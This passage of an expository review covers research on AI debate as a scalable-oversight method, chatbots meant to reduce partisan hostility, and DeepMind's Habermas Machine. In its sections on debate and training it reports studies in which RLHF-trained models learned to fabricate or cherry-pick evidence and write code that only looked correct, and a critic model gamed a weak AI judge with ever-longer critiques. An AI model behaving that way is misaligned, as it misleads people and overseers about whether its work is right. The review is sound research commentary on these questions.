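But much of the benefit came from the genuine quotations. AI judges did better when the debaters could only quote than when they could only argue. Without verified quotations, a debater could invent a different story.

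### When the judge has the same information

In Khan's experiment, the judge had not read the story, so the debaters could help just by reporting what was in it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether debate also helps a judge who can see everything the debaters see but reasons less well. The study used only AI judges and nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and college-level science.

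Debate beat a single adviser on every kind of task. But when judges and debaters had the same information, debate gave judges little or no advantage over answering alone. When the debaters had an article that the judge lacked, debate usually helped, but less than letting the judge read the article.

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a single AI adviser that is wrong half the time is also a weak baseline to compare debate against. When they let the adviser choose its own side, it chose correctly on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. Debate then no longer made judges more accurate overall, because they were much better at noticing when the AI had chosen wrongly but somewhat worse at accepting its answer when it had chosen correctly.

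### Contested claims and judges with prior beliefs

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject many people have strong feelings about, whereas few have strong feelings about a science-fiction story they haven't read. The researchers recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream views on the disease and half with skeptical ones, and gave them claims that experts had checked against scientific articles, such as that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks.

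Each judge called a claim true or false, then questioned either two opposing copies of GPT-4o or a single copy, and answered again. The AIs had relevant sources to cite. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after the questioning, from 448 sessions with two copies and 448 with one.

| Judges | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 |
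| Skeptical views | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points for both mainstream and skeptical judges. The figures in the abstract, "+15.2%" for mainstream judges and "+4.7%" for skeptical ones, differ because they compare final accuracy after a debate with final accuracy after a single adviser. The mainstream figure is larger mainly because the single adviser made mainstream judges less accurate. The skeptical figure could be due to chance.

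A single adviser did the most damage when it was wrong and the judge had started out right. Only 49% of those judges kept their correct answer, and only 40% of those with mainstream views did. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of all debate sessions, compared with 22.9% of all sessions with a single adviser.

But judges did better with a single adviser who was right than with a debate. Across the combined sessions in Rahman and colleagues' results, judges ended up correct about 84% of the time after hearing a right adviser and 37% of the time after hearing a wrong one. If an adviser is right with probability *p*, the judge's expected accuracy is 84*p* + 37(1 − *p*), which equals debate's 70% when *p* is about 0.7. So debate made judges more accurate only if the adviser would be wrong more than about 30% of the time. An assistant that tries to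 answer honestly might well be wrong less often than that. A campaign's assistant argues for whatever the campaign wants, so a listener has less reason to trust it alone.

The newest test is less conclusive. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the participants started with a false general belief about their topic. Claude Opus 4.5 made the arguments, and each participant judged only one question so that one debate could not affect the next.

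Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. After advice from a single adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance. However, the debate group happened to start below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its gain may be a drift back toward 50%.

Developers who wanted to check messages at scale would need AI judges, which benefit less reliably from debate. In the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that a critic helped in three of five pairings of models on programming and logic problems. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them.

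### Whether the truth has an advantage

In Khan's debates, a model was more persuasive when it argued for the correct answer, and this advantage was largest for the most persuasive models. Kenton and colleagues also found an advantage for the correct side, but on questions without a source text, that advantage did not clearly grow with the debaters' skill.

Style can erase this advantage. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that rhetorical devices such as jargon and extra length moved people's verdicts 8.6 points toward whichever side used them, right or wrong, even though an opponent could reply. A judge may also miss a flaw even after an opponent points it out. Kenton and colleagues read logic debates that their best AI judge had got wrong and found that this had often happened.

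The premise that lies are easier to refute than to defend holds best when the debaters can point to evidence the judge can check. The bus campaigner's opponent could show voters the new timetable, but neither side could prove in the same way that better buses are worth a higher sales tax.

### Equal skill

Most of these experiments made the two sides equal by having a model argue against a copy of itself. Even then, the most common reason Khan's human judges reached a wrong verdict was that the debater defending the correct answer had chosen poor quotations.

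Real opponents are often unequal. In text conversations, AI persuaded people more effectively than even champion debaters did, so a volunteer without AI is far less persuasive than a campaign's chatbot. If both campaigns rent the same commercial model, they may write about equally well, but one may have more money to spend on reaching voters.

### Training for a judge's approval

Developers commonly train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model predicts how people would rate an answer. This resembles the single-adviser experiment, because there is usually no opponent to point out the answer's mistakes to the rater.

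Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how this training affects small models. People had three minutes to judge an answer about a long story, or ten minutes to judge a computer program. They approved 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points more of the outputs after the models were trained, but the outputs were correct barely more often.

The models had become better at making wrong answers look right. In one version of the story task, people approved 41.0% of the wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterward. The reward model in that version had learned from ratings that Khan's team had collected from people asked only to reward correctness. The trained model cherry-picked or fabricated evidence for its answers. The trained programming model wrote faulty code that passed the simple tests people tended to run.

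The time limits probably made the problem worse, since a careful reader would catch more errors. But someone skimming a campaign letter spends less than three minutes on it, so a developer who trained a writing assistant on readers' approval could expect similar results. Higher approval would not show that the letters had become more accurate.

Adding an opponent during training seems to help. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems using the verdicts of a weaker AI judge. When the model trained alone, the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. When a critic argued against each solution, accuracy peaked slightly higher, at 74.7% instead of 72.6%, and stayed near its peak for much longer. Training with the correct answers reached 77.3%.

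The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was correct. The researchers had to limit its critiques to 150 words, which also left less room to explain real errors. They could detect the exploitation because each math problem had a known answer. A developer who trained two AIs to argue about a sales tax would have no known answer to help them detect that one AI was winning by writing more.

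### Winning a debate and informing a listener

The experiments with a known correct answer let researchers measure whether the judge had learned something, while ordinary debating contests measure only who won. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) entered Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from 2024, in 100 Oxford-style debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Five people rated each debate without knowing who the debaters were.

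The model won 51.2% of the time, about the rate expected between equal opponents, and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters. It generally scored higher than the humans on presentation, including clarity, confidence and formality, and about the same on most measures of substance, including evidence and originality.

The raters' views tended to move toward the side they had named the winner, whether it was human or AI. They may have moved because that side argued better, or named it the winner because they were already coming around to it. Either way, the shift does not show that they understood the question better, since they would also have moved toward a side that won only by sounding confident. To find out whether a debate informs people, researchers would have to test what the audience knows, as Rahman's team did, or ask them to explain the case they rejected. These studies also did not measure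 hostility, as studies in which people debate a chatbot themselves usually do.

### Drafting the opposing case

Before sending a message, a communicator can use the same idea by asking the assistant for the strongest case against it. For the bus letter, a good reply would mention the merged routes and the burden of a sales tax on poor households. The campaigner could then correct the misleading claim and answer the objection about the tax. A full debate may be unnecessary, because Elasky and colleagues found that a single independent critique gave most of the benefit and further rebuttals added no measurable benefit.

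The assistant may need to be told to argue hard enough. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compared debate essays by people with essays that AI models wrote under default instructions. One rebuttal paragraph followed another 21.2% of the time in the human essays and 10.9% of the time in the AI essays. The models more often moved straight from a rebuttal to a proposal. A campaigner could ask for an opposing letter with no concessions or compromise, preferably in a new conversation, where the assistant hasn't already written the letter in favour.

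Seeing the opposing case helps the audience only if the communicator acts on it. A campaign that cares only about votes could use it to decide which facts to omit. Voters would be better protected if they received both letters together, perhaps in a county voter guide, but the campaigner has little reason to pay to print the other side's argument. Most readers will therefore get only one letter, from an adviser whose side was set before it looked at the evidence.

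## Chatbots meant to reduce hostility between partisans

A developer can also build a chatbot to make people less hostile to their political opponents, and judge it by how warmly people feel toward those opponents afterward. Three American experiments from 2026 tested such chatbots. In the first, people questioned a chatbot playing a member of the other party. In the second, the chatbot sometimes held opinions that people did not expect from its party. In the third, people argued with the chatbot.

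### Learning what the other party thinks

Lira Luttges and colleagues had 248 Democrats and 252 Republicans talk with GPT-4o for ten minutes about environmental policy. The chatbot answered as a typical member of the other party, and the participants' task was to learn how that party thinks. Participants' warmth toward the other party rose by 4.3 points on a 100-point scale.

This study had no control group, so people might have given warmer answers only because they guessed what the researchers wanted. Two randomized trials with Democrats give stronger evidence. In the ten-minute trial, the difference between people who talked with a Republican chatbot and people who discussed cats and dogs was 12.2 points. In the other, 1,104 Democrats talked for five minutes, and the difference was 9.8 points. It is unclear why the trials found larger effects than the uncontrolled study. The trials tested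 Democrats, who gained more than Republicans in the uncontrolled study, but not by enough to explain the gap.

The conversations also affected behavior. After a five-minute chat about either immigration or pets, 1,069 people chose between spending three minutes talking with a real member of the other party and three minutes reflecting on their own death. They had to do whichever they chose. After the immigration chat, 67% chose to talk with the other party's member, compared with 61% after the pet chat.

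Those percentages suggest that many people expect such conversations to be unpleasant. In a separate study, participants considered three minutes with a human opponent about as bad as 9.7 minutes of thinking about death, compared with 5.1 minutes for an AI opponent. People should therefore be more willing to talk with a chatbot than with a human opponent, but still not eager to do so.

The chatbot seems to have worked mainly by correcting false beliefs. Democrats thought the average Republican opposed environmentally friendly products, when the average Republican mildly favored them. On a five-point scale of support, Republicans averaged 3.7. The Republican chatbot's own answers averaged 3.1, which understated their support but was closer to the truth than the Democrats' guesses. A chatbot like this could mislead someone who already had an accurate picture of the other party. Lira Luttges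 and colleagues suggest calibrating it with real survey data.

They also had a language model rate all 4,012 conversations. The partisan chatbots differed from the pet chatbots more in how often they contradicted stereotypes than in how friendly or empathic they were. In the ten-minute trial, the pet chatbot was rated more empathic than the partisan one. The researchers did not vary information and friendliness separately, so this explanation remains tentative.

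### Two ways to lower the score

Kim and colleagues varied the chatbot's party and its opinion independently, which is difficult with human partners because party often predicts opinion. Each of 1,983 Democrats and Republicans wrote their view on an issue, then had up to four exchanges with GPT-4.1. For example, a Democrat who opposed tariffs might talk with a Republican chatbot that also opposed them.

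The main outcome was affective polarization, which is hard to interpret because it is the difference between two ratings. Suppose someone rates their own party at 75 and the other party at 25, for a score of 50. These three changes all lower the score to 44:

- Warmth toward the other party rises to 31, and 75 − 31 = 44.
- Warmth toward their own party falls to 69, and 69 − 25 = 44.
- Warmth falls toward both, to 65 and 21, and 65 − 21 = 44. The score has improved even though this person now likes the other party less.

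The starting figures are realistic. In the Polarization Research Lab's *Election 2024 Report*, Democrats rated other Democrats at 75.9 on average, while Republicans rated Democrats at 30.3.

Kim and colleagues found the first two patterns. The table shows changes, in points, compared with people whose chatbot belonged to their own party and agreed with them. The +0.8 and −0.7 follow from the other figures.

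| Chatbot | Warmth toward own party | Warmth toward other party | Affective polarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own party, disagreed | −2.3 | +0.8 | −3.1 |
| Other party, agreed | −1.0 | +4.3 | −5.3 |
| Other party, disagreed | −0.7 | +2.3 | −3.0 |

The result in the last row disappeared when the researchers counted only people who had correctly identified the chatbot's position. They suggest that the result may have come from the chatbot's civility, which was part of its instructions. Every group in the experiment also had a political conversation, so some of the differences could arise because talking with an agreeable member of one's own party *raises* polarization.

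People's own views on the issue did not measurably change, but they came to see the parties as closer together. After talking with a member of the other party who agreed with them, they reduced their estimate of the distance between the two parties' positions by 9.6 points, compared with an average gap of 49.5 points beforehand. Talking with a member of their own party who disagreed with them narrowed the perceived gap by 4.6 points.

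*Understanding the success and failure of online political debate* reports an earlier experiment in Britain and the United States. Affective polarization was lower when a counterargument came from someone in the participant's own party than when it came from someone in the other party or a nonpartisan. The evidence for this difference is weak after correction for multiple tests, and in Kim's experiment the two disagreeing chatbots did about equally well.

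Raising warmth toward the other party is the better match for the problem. *Does Affective Polarization Contribute to Democratic Backsliding in America?* (Druckman, Green and Iyengar, 2023) reports that the average gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party grew from about 25 points in the 1970s and 1980s to more than 50. Most of the growth came from ratings of the other party, which fell from about 48 to about 20. People can also become less hostile without becoming less loyal to their own party. *Partisan Hearts, Polarized Minds?* (Bankert and Zingher, 2026) notes that researchers increasingly recognize that strong partisanship does not inevitably produce hostility to the other side.

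A designer should therefore record users' ratings of their own party and the opposing party separately. A reward model trained only on the difference would reward an assistant equally for making opponents seem decent and for making the user's own party seem worse. Few users would expect a tool advertised as reducing hostility to make them like their own party less, though that is not always bad, since they may have thought the party more united or more sensible than it is.

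User satisfaction is also a poor guide to whether a chatbot reduces polarization. Kim's participants were most satisfied with the chatbot that shared both their party and their opinion. On a five-point scale, satisfaction was 0.3 points lower with the chatbot that shared their opinion but not their party, and 0.7 to 0.8 points lower with the two chatbots that disagreed with them. Training a chatbot on users' ratings would probably push it toward the kind of conversation that left people most polarized.

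### Arguing with a chatbot

In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) tested whether people become less hostile by defending their own view or by defending the opposite one. Classroom research on debate had favored defending the opposite view, because it makes students think through their opponents' reasons.

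The experiment had 527 participants, of whom 469 argued with GPT-5.1 and 58 wrote an essay alone. The chatbot played an outspoken acquaintance at a party who took the other side on a subject such as voting by mail. It was either adversarial, trying to win, or collaborative, looking for common ground. The typical conversation lasted 16 minutes. The researchers measured hostility as the difference between people's opinions of those who shared their position on the issue and those who did not, so the results concern hostility between sides of an issue rather than between political parties.

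Arguing for one's own side reduced this difference by 0.21 standard deviations more than arguing for the opposite side. This may be because people who defended their own view read a fluent case for the other side, while those who played devil's advocate read a fluent case for what they already believed, which may have reassured them that they were right. About 17% of the devil's advocates did not argue against the chatbot, which probably made their conversations look less effective than they could be.

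The chatbot's tone made a difference only for the devil's advocates, whose hostility a collaborative chatbot reduced by 0.26 standard deviations more than an adversarial one did.

When Zhu and colleagues pooled all the AI conditions, the chatbot was no better than the essay at reducing hostility. But among people who defended their own view, the chatbot did 0.33 standard deviations better than the essay, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among devil's advocates, it made almost no difference. With only 58 essay writers, the experiment could easily have missed a modest advantage for the chatbot.

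In one unfavorable result, people who defended their own view to the chatbot ended up 0.35 standard deviations lower in support for democratic norms than people who defended it in an essay. This is weak evidence of harm, because 44% of all answers were already at the top of the scale before the task and could only stay there or fall, and the researchers did not adjust for the number of comparisons they made. People who argued their own side with the chatbot and completed both of the study's sessions showed no clear overall change in support for democratic norms.

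Unlike in Kim's experiment, people's opinions also moved. Those who defended their own view shifted toward the chatbot's position by 0.43 standard deviations more than the essay writers did. Arguing one's own side reduced hostility more than playing devil's advocate did, and the researchers estimate that the opinion shift could account for only 15% of that difference. Still, a campaign could present such a chatbot as a way to reduce hostility and gain supporters from it.

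### How long warmer feelings last

None of the three experiments showed much lasting effect. A week after the five-minute conversations, the difference in warmth that Lira Luttges and colleagues measured had fallen from 9.8 points to 1.0, which could be due to chance. When they combined both trials, a small effect remained, mostly among the more extreme partisans.

Kim and colleagues surveyed 1,627 of their participants again after at least four weeks. People who had met a member of their own party who disagreed with them still saw their party's position as farther from their own. No other effect was still detectable, and warmth toward the other party had returned to the level of the comparison group.

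In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the reduction in hostility was gone two weeks later. But the second session covered a new issue, and therefore different opponents, so it can't show whether people still felt warmer toward the opponents they had discussed the first time.

Conversations between people have the same problem. In Santoro and Broockman's *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, people from opposing parties talked to each other about their idea of a perfect day. The conversations reduced affective polarization by about as much as it had risen over two decades, but the effect was gone within three months.

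*Why Depolarization is Hard*, by Derek Holliday, Yphtach Lelkes and Sean Westwood, shows that such decay is typical. According to Dartmouth's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* (2025), three-quarters of the average improvement disappeared within a week. At that rate, the average gain of 5.4 points would shrink to about 1.4 points after one week and 0.3 after two.

The team also ran two new experiments to test whether more treatment would help. One gave 3,500 people several treatments in a single sitting, and the other gave more than 5,000 people a repeat treatment later. Neither produced substantially larger or longer-lasting effects. Lira Luttges and colleagues hoped that people could return to a chatbot whenever they liked, and these results are discouraging for that idea, although a series of conversations might work better than repeated survey treatments.

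Changes in opinion seem to last longer than reductions in hostility. In the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, more than a third of the change in opinion remained after a month. One likely reason is that people rarely hear new arguments about an obscure policy, whereas the news gives them fresh reasons to dislike the other party every day. Westwood similarly argues that efforts aimed at individuals will struggle as long as outrage wins politicians votes and media outlets viewers.

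### Whether warmer feelings protect democracy

American experiments give little support to a common reason for reducing partisan hostility, the expectation that it will make voters less tolerant of politicians who break democratic rules. *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability?* (Broockman, Kalla and Westwood, 2023) describes five experiments with 12,341 people. The experiments reduced affective polarization by as much as it had grown in three decades but found no effect on political choices, such as how people responded to information about their own representatives.

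In *Interventions reducing affective polarization do not improve anti-democratic attitudes*, Chu, Stagnaro and colleagues (2023) tested three published treatments on 8,385 people and reached the same conclusion. According to Scientific American, one treatment had people think of a friend from the other party. Afterward they felt less hostile but were no less willing to sacrifice democratic principles.

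The Strengthening Democracy megastudy, published as *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues, 2024), randomly assigned 32,059 Democrats and Republicans to one of 25 treatments or a control group. It measured animosity with a feeling thermometer and by how much of 50 cents each person gave to a stranger from the other party. On average, the treatments reduced animosity by about 5 points out of 100.

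A chatbot that asked people to guess the parties' positions and then corrected their guesses reduced animosity by 3.3 points. The most effective of the treatments tested, a beer commercial, reduced it by 10.5 points but did little to change antidemocratic attitudes. *Political polarization threatens fairness and reciprocity in the USA* describes how pairs of strangers in the commercial build a bar together, learn that they disagree about subjects such as feminism, and stay for a drink.

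The researchers measured every outcome for every treatment, so they could check whether the treatments that reduced animosity most also improved other attitudes most. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two effects rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated.

| Attitude | Correlation with the effect on animosity |
|---|---|
| Distrust of people in general | 0.73 |
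| Avoiding friendships and other contact with the other party | 0.71 |
| Opposition to cooperation between the parties | 0.60 |
| Willingness to vote for undemocratic candidates of one's own party | 0.56 |
| Rejecting facts that favor the other party | 0.45 |
| Support for undemocratic practices, such as refusing to accept an election loss | 0.25 |
| Support for partisan violence | −0.02 |

Academics and practitioners had predicted correlations of about 0.5 for the last two rows. The result for violence clearly contradicts that prediction. The result for undemocratic practices is less decisive, because a correlation of 0.25 across only 25 treatments is compatible with true values from roughly −0.2 to 0.6.

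Individual treatments show more clearly that a message can reduce animosity without reducing support for undemocratic practices. One told people that most Democrats and Republicans belong to an "exhausted majority" tired of political conflict. It reduced animosity by 10.2 points but increased support for undemocratic practices. Two other treatments that reduced animosity also increased this support. A developer who selected messages only for reducing animosity could therefore choose one that weakens support for democratic rules.

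### The case for reducing hostility anyway

Voelkel and colleagues still think animosity matters, partly because of the results for undemocratic candidates. People may dislike rule-breaking in principle but vote for a rule-breaker from their own party to keep the other party out, and that motive should weaken as hostility falls. But only the four treatments that reduced animosity most, by 9 points or more, also clearly reduced support for such candidates. The Republican chatbots immediately raised Democrats' warmth by about that much, but Lira Luttges and colleagues did not measure antidemocratic attitudes.

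The United States may also be an unusual case. The University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous?* describes a 2026 experiment in nine democracies, in which some participants listed things they had in common with their political opponents. Where this increased warmth toward opponents, the gain was 3 to 10 points. Support for basic democratic rights, such as the other side's right to contest elections, also rose in Britain, Germany, Poland and Sweden, but mostly did not in the United States and Italy.

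Lars Erik Berntzen, one of the researchers, suggests that American polarization may have become too high for an experiment to reduce. That can't be the whole explanation, because the exercise made Americans warmer toward their opponents, as did most treatments in the megastudy. Their support for democratic rights did not increase. The results from the other four countries also have a weakness, because listing similarities might persuade people directly that opponents deserve equal rights, rather than by making them feel warmer. Still, *Affective Polarization and Democratic Erosion* reports an experiment in Chile that also found that affective polarization can erode support for democracy, although few Chileans identify with a party.

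Druckman and colleagues find "scant evidence" that hostility directly causes democratic decline in the United States. They say such decline typically depends on what political leaders do. They still think hostility is worth reducing because it probably makes government work less well, for instance by making compromise harder. They would rather address the causes of hostility than its symptoms.

Partisan hostility also does damage outside politics. Voelkel and colleagues cite research linking it to poor mental health, strained family relationships and discrimination at work. Lira Luttges and colleagues cite a study of smartphone locations which found that Thanksgiving dinners ended earlier when guests came from different political parties. Someone who wants relatives to get along has a reason to reduce hostility whether or not doing so changes any votes.

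A designer whose main concern is democracy could more directly correct people's mistaken beliefs about their opponents. One treatment in the megastudy asked people how many of their opponents supported undemocratic actions, then showed them survey results with the true figure, which was much lower. This reduced support for undemocratic practices by 5.8 points, more than any other treatment, and also reduced animosity and support for partisan violence. A chatbot or writing assistant could easily supply such figures, but it should take them from actual surveys, because a model asked to speak for Republicans from memory made them sound more extreme than they are.

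## The Habermas Machine and AI-written group statements

An AI can look for a text that people on both sides will accept, instead of trying to change how they feel about their opponents. Google DeepMind's best-known attempt is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people who reason together under ideal conditions will reach agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the system and its tests on 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants supply the opinions and then judge the text, so they are both communicator and audience.

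### How the system writes a statement

About five people consider a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They never talk to each other.

1. Each member privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts 16 candidate group statements.
3. A reward model predicts how each member would rank the candidates, based on what that member wrote.
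4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.
5. The system repeats the drafting and the simulated vote to produce several winners. The members then rank these themselves, and the same voting rule picks the group's choice.
6. Each member privately criticizes the chosen statement. The system drafts revised versions that take the criticisms into account, and the members vote again.

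This takes about 15 minutes per question. Both models are versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from 2022, and the team trained them on data from 2,473 people. The drafting model learned from group statements that people had rated highly. The reward model learned from people's actual rankings. For each member, it gives a statement *x* a score *r*(*x*), and the scores of two statements determine how likely the member is to prefer the first:

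*P*(*x* over *y*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Training adjusts the scores until they match the rankings as closely as possible.

### An example with three members

Suppose three residents discuss the bus measure. One supports it, one opposes it, and one is a bus rider with a low income who worries about higher prices. The model drafts three statements:

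- **A:** The county should raise the sales tax to pay for more buses.
- **B:** The county needs better buses but should not fund them in a way that falls hardest on poor households.
- **C:** The county should improve its buses without raising any tax.

The reward model might predict these scores:

| Member | A | B | C | Predicted ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter | 2.0 | 1.2 | −1.0 | A, B, C |
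| Rider | −0.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 | B, C, A |
| Opponent | −1.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 | C, B, A |

If each member could vote for only one statement, the statements would tie. The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which compares the statements in pairs. B beats both A and C by two votes to one, so B wins. When no statement beats all the others, the method compares the strength of chains of victories. Adding near-copies of B would not split its vote.

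The opponent might then object that B assumes the county needs more money. A revised statement could add that the county should first look for savings in its budget.

The result depends heavily on who takes part. If a second supporter replaced the rider, A would beat both rivals by two votes to one, even though the opponent ranks it last. The voting rule therefore doesn't require approval from both camps, as a bridging score would.

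*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) instead proposes seeking the best outcome for the least satisfied member. With two supporters and one opponent, that rule would still choose B. But unlike the Schulze method, which counts a strong dislike no more than a mild one, the rule requires comparing how strongly different people feel, and that might reward members who exaggerate.

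### Comparison with human mediators

To compare the system with people, Tessler's team formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus for writing the statement their group preferred. The other members chose the system's statement over the mediator's 56% of the time. This is a modest lead over amateurs, and a professional mediator might do better. The system was also faster, taking seconds rather than the several minutes the mediators needed.

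The system's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but members endorsed them more even after the analysis accounted for length. A separate panel of 155 readers found them clearer and more informative. The paper's summary says outside judges also gave the system higher ratings for "perceived fairness", but the main text reports no significant difference in whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The readers did think the system's statements were less likely to express the writer's own opinion.

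The criticism round helped. In three further sets of groups, members preferred the revised statement to the first one between 64% and 68% of the time. To check whether members favored it simply because it came later, the researchers ran another experiment in which some revisions ignored the criticisms. Members ranked the revisions that used the criticisms above those that ignored them.

### Whether the groups became less divided

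Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the difference between the shares of a group on each side of a question. A group that splits four to one scores 60 (80 − 20). The average score rose by about eight points after people used the system. In a group of five, one person switching from the minority to the majority adds 40 points, so the average gain equals one such switch in every five discussions. In the first set of groups, the share that agreed unanimously rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

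In 75 other groups, people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and agreement did not change. This suggests that the group statements did more than expose people to other views. But the researchers recruited these groups separately, and the members did not write criticisms. The extra thinking involved in writing them may explain part of the difference.

The agreement score reflects how many people are on each side, not how far apart their views are, so it does not measure issue polarization. If a mild opponent of the bus measure changes sides, agreement rises, but the remaining opponents are on average further from the supporters.

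### The treatment of minority views

To estimate whose views the statements reflected, the researchers used a model that converts text into numbers to place each text on a line from disagreement to agreement. In groups that disagreed, the minority made up 29% of members on average. Minority opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. The weight probably rose because dissatisfied members had criticized the first version.

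The measure is rough, since where people's written opinions fell on this line explained only 41% of the variation in their ratings of the issue.

Although the revised statements gave the minority extra weight, opinions moved more often toward the majority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, and the minority in 20% to 26%. Including a view in a statement therefore doesn't necessarily persuade people to adopt it.

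### The citizens' assembly

Most participants came from an online recruitment platform. For a more realistic test, the team recruited 200 people representative of the UK population through the Sortition Foundation, which finds members for citizens' assemblies. They met online for three weekly one-hour sessions and discussed nine questions. Unlike most citizens' assemblies, this one had no expert testimony.

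Agreement within groups rose again. On five questions, people in different groups also tended to move the same way. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. The evidence was weaker for shifts toward encouraging national pride, raising the minimum wage and reaching net-zero emissions. Views on Brexit did not change.

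The researchers concluded that bias in the AI did not cause these shifts, because groups that received more statements in favor of a position were not significantly more likely to move toward it. That test could miss a bias that affected every group equally. Four of the five shifts were toward positions usually associated with the left, which could reflect the participants' reasoning or a slant in the statements. A second assembly with human mediators would help distinguish between these explanations.

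### What the system optimizes

The Habermas Machine selects statements by how much its reward model predicts each member will agree with them. Its training also included people's ratings of how well statements were argued, but no measure of truth or hostility.

If five residents all believed that the county had cut 12 bus routes, when it had actually merged them, they would probably endorse a statement that repeated the claim. If all five supported the measure, they might also endorse a statement accusing its opponents of not caring how the elderly get to a doctor. Predicted endorsement would be high in both cases. A diverse group offers some protection, because a member who knows better or feels insulted can object.

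The developers also did not set out to persuade anyone. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025), by members of the same research group, explains that the mediator was trained only to produce consensus statements from what participants wrote. People's opinions still changed, but the direction depends on the group's opinions and any slant in the model, whereas in a persuasion campaign the communicator chooses it in advance.

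### Objections and replies

Philosophers and political scientists have questioned whether this process counts as deliberation. *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (Palomo Hernández, 2025) argues that the design puts too much value on agreement and reduces people's role to writing and rating opinions. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes a related argument by Volpe, who points out that Habermas did not make consensus the goal of deliberation. On this view, a statement that everyone endorses because it is carefully worded has little value if nobody has weighed the reasons behind it.

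Tessler conceded at a public talk that the method is "minimally deliberative", according to The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025). In a later essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), Tessler and several of the system's other developers reply that common ground can consist of points people accept for the purposes of discussion, even if they don't all believe them. They add that a statement can record where a group agrees and where it disagrees, and that people remain free to reject the statement.

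This is a good answer to the objection that the consensus was forced, but it does not show that reasons changed people's minds. Researchers could test that by giving some groups statements with reasons and other groups statements with only positions.

A second objection is that the participants never meet. In *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM), Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that the experiments did not measure how participants' attitudes toward each other changed, and that deliberation depends on trust, empathy and mutual respect. The developers accept that their method loses much of this. They reply that privacy reduces social pressure, and that a group drafting a document may need less trust than one resolving a conflict. They add that public decisions affect more people than could fit in a room, which favors methods that include more of them.

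Those are sound arguments for using the system to draft a text, but they give no reason to expect lower affective polarization. The conversations that made people warmer toward opponents in other experiments were with an opponent or a chatbot playing one, and the Habermas Machine removes that contact. Group statements might still correct false beliefs about what opponents think, but the team did not test this.

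Statements may also become vague because every specific proposal gives somebody a reason to object. The developers acknowledge that large groups could end up with short, bland statements. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 groups of ten, finding common ground in each, and combining the results in two further rounds. Residents could inspect the statements at every stage, but a specific proposal would have to survive three rounds of compromise.

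*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) tested the problem on a public platform that uses the same voting rule. Across ten discussions, AI judges compared the platform's statements with those of a model simply told to be specific. A statement's score for how well it represented members is the share of comparisons in which the judge preferred it to an ordinary AI summary.

| Statement | Judge | Represents members | Specific enough to act on (1–5) |
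|---|---|---|---|
| Platform's winner | GPT-5.4 mini | 62% | 2.2 |
| Platform's winner | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93% | 1.5 |
| Told to be specific | GPT-5.4 mini | 26% | 3.9 |
| Told to be specific | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 2.9 |

Low and colleagues conclude that a statement cannot be both highly representative and highly specific. The GPT judge's scores support this, but in the Claude judge's scores, the specific statements were almost as representative as the less specific ones. Without human ratings, it is hard to know which judge is right.

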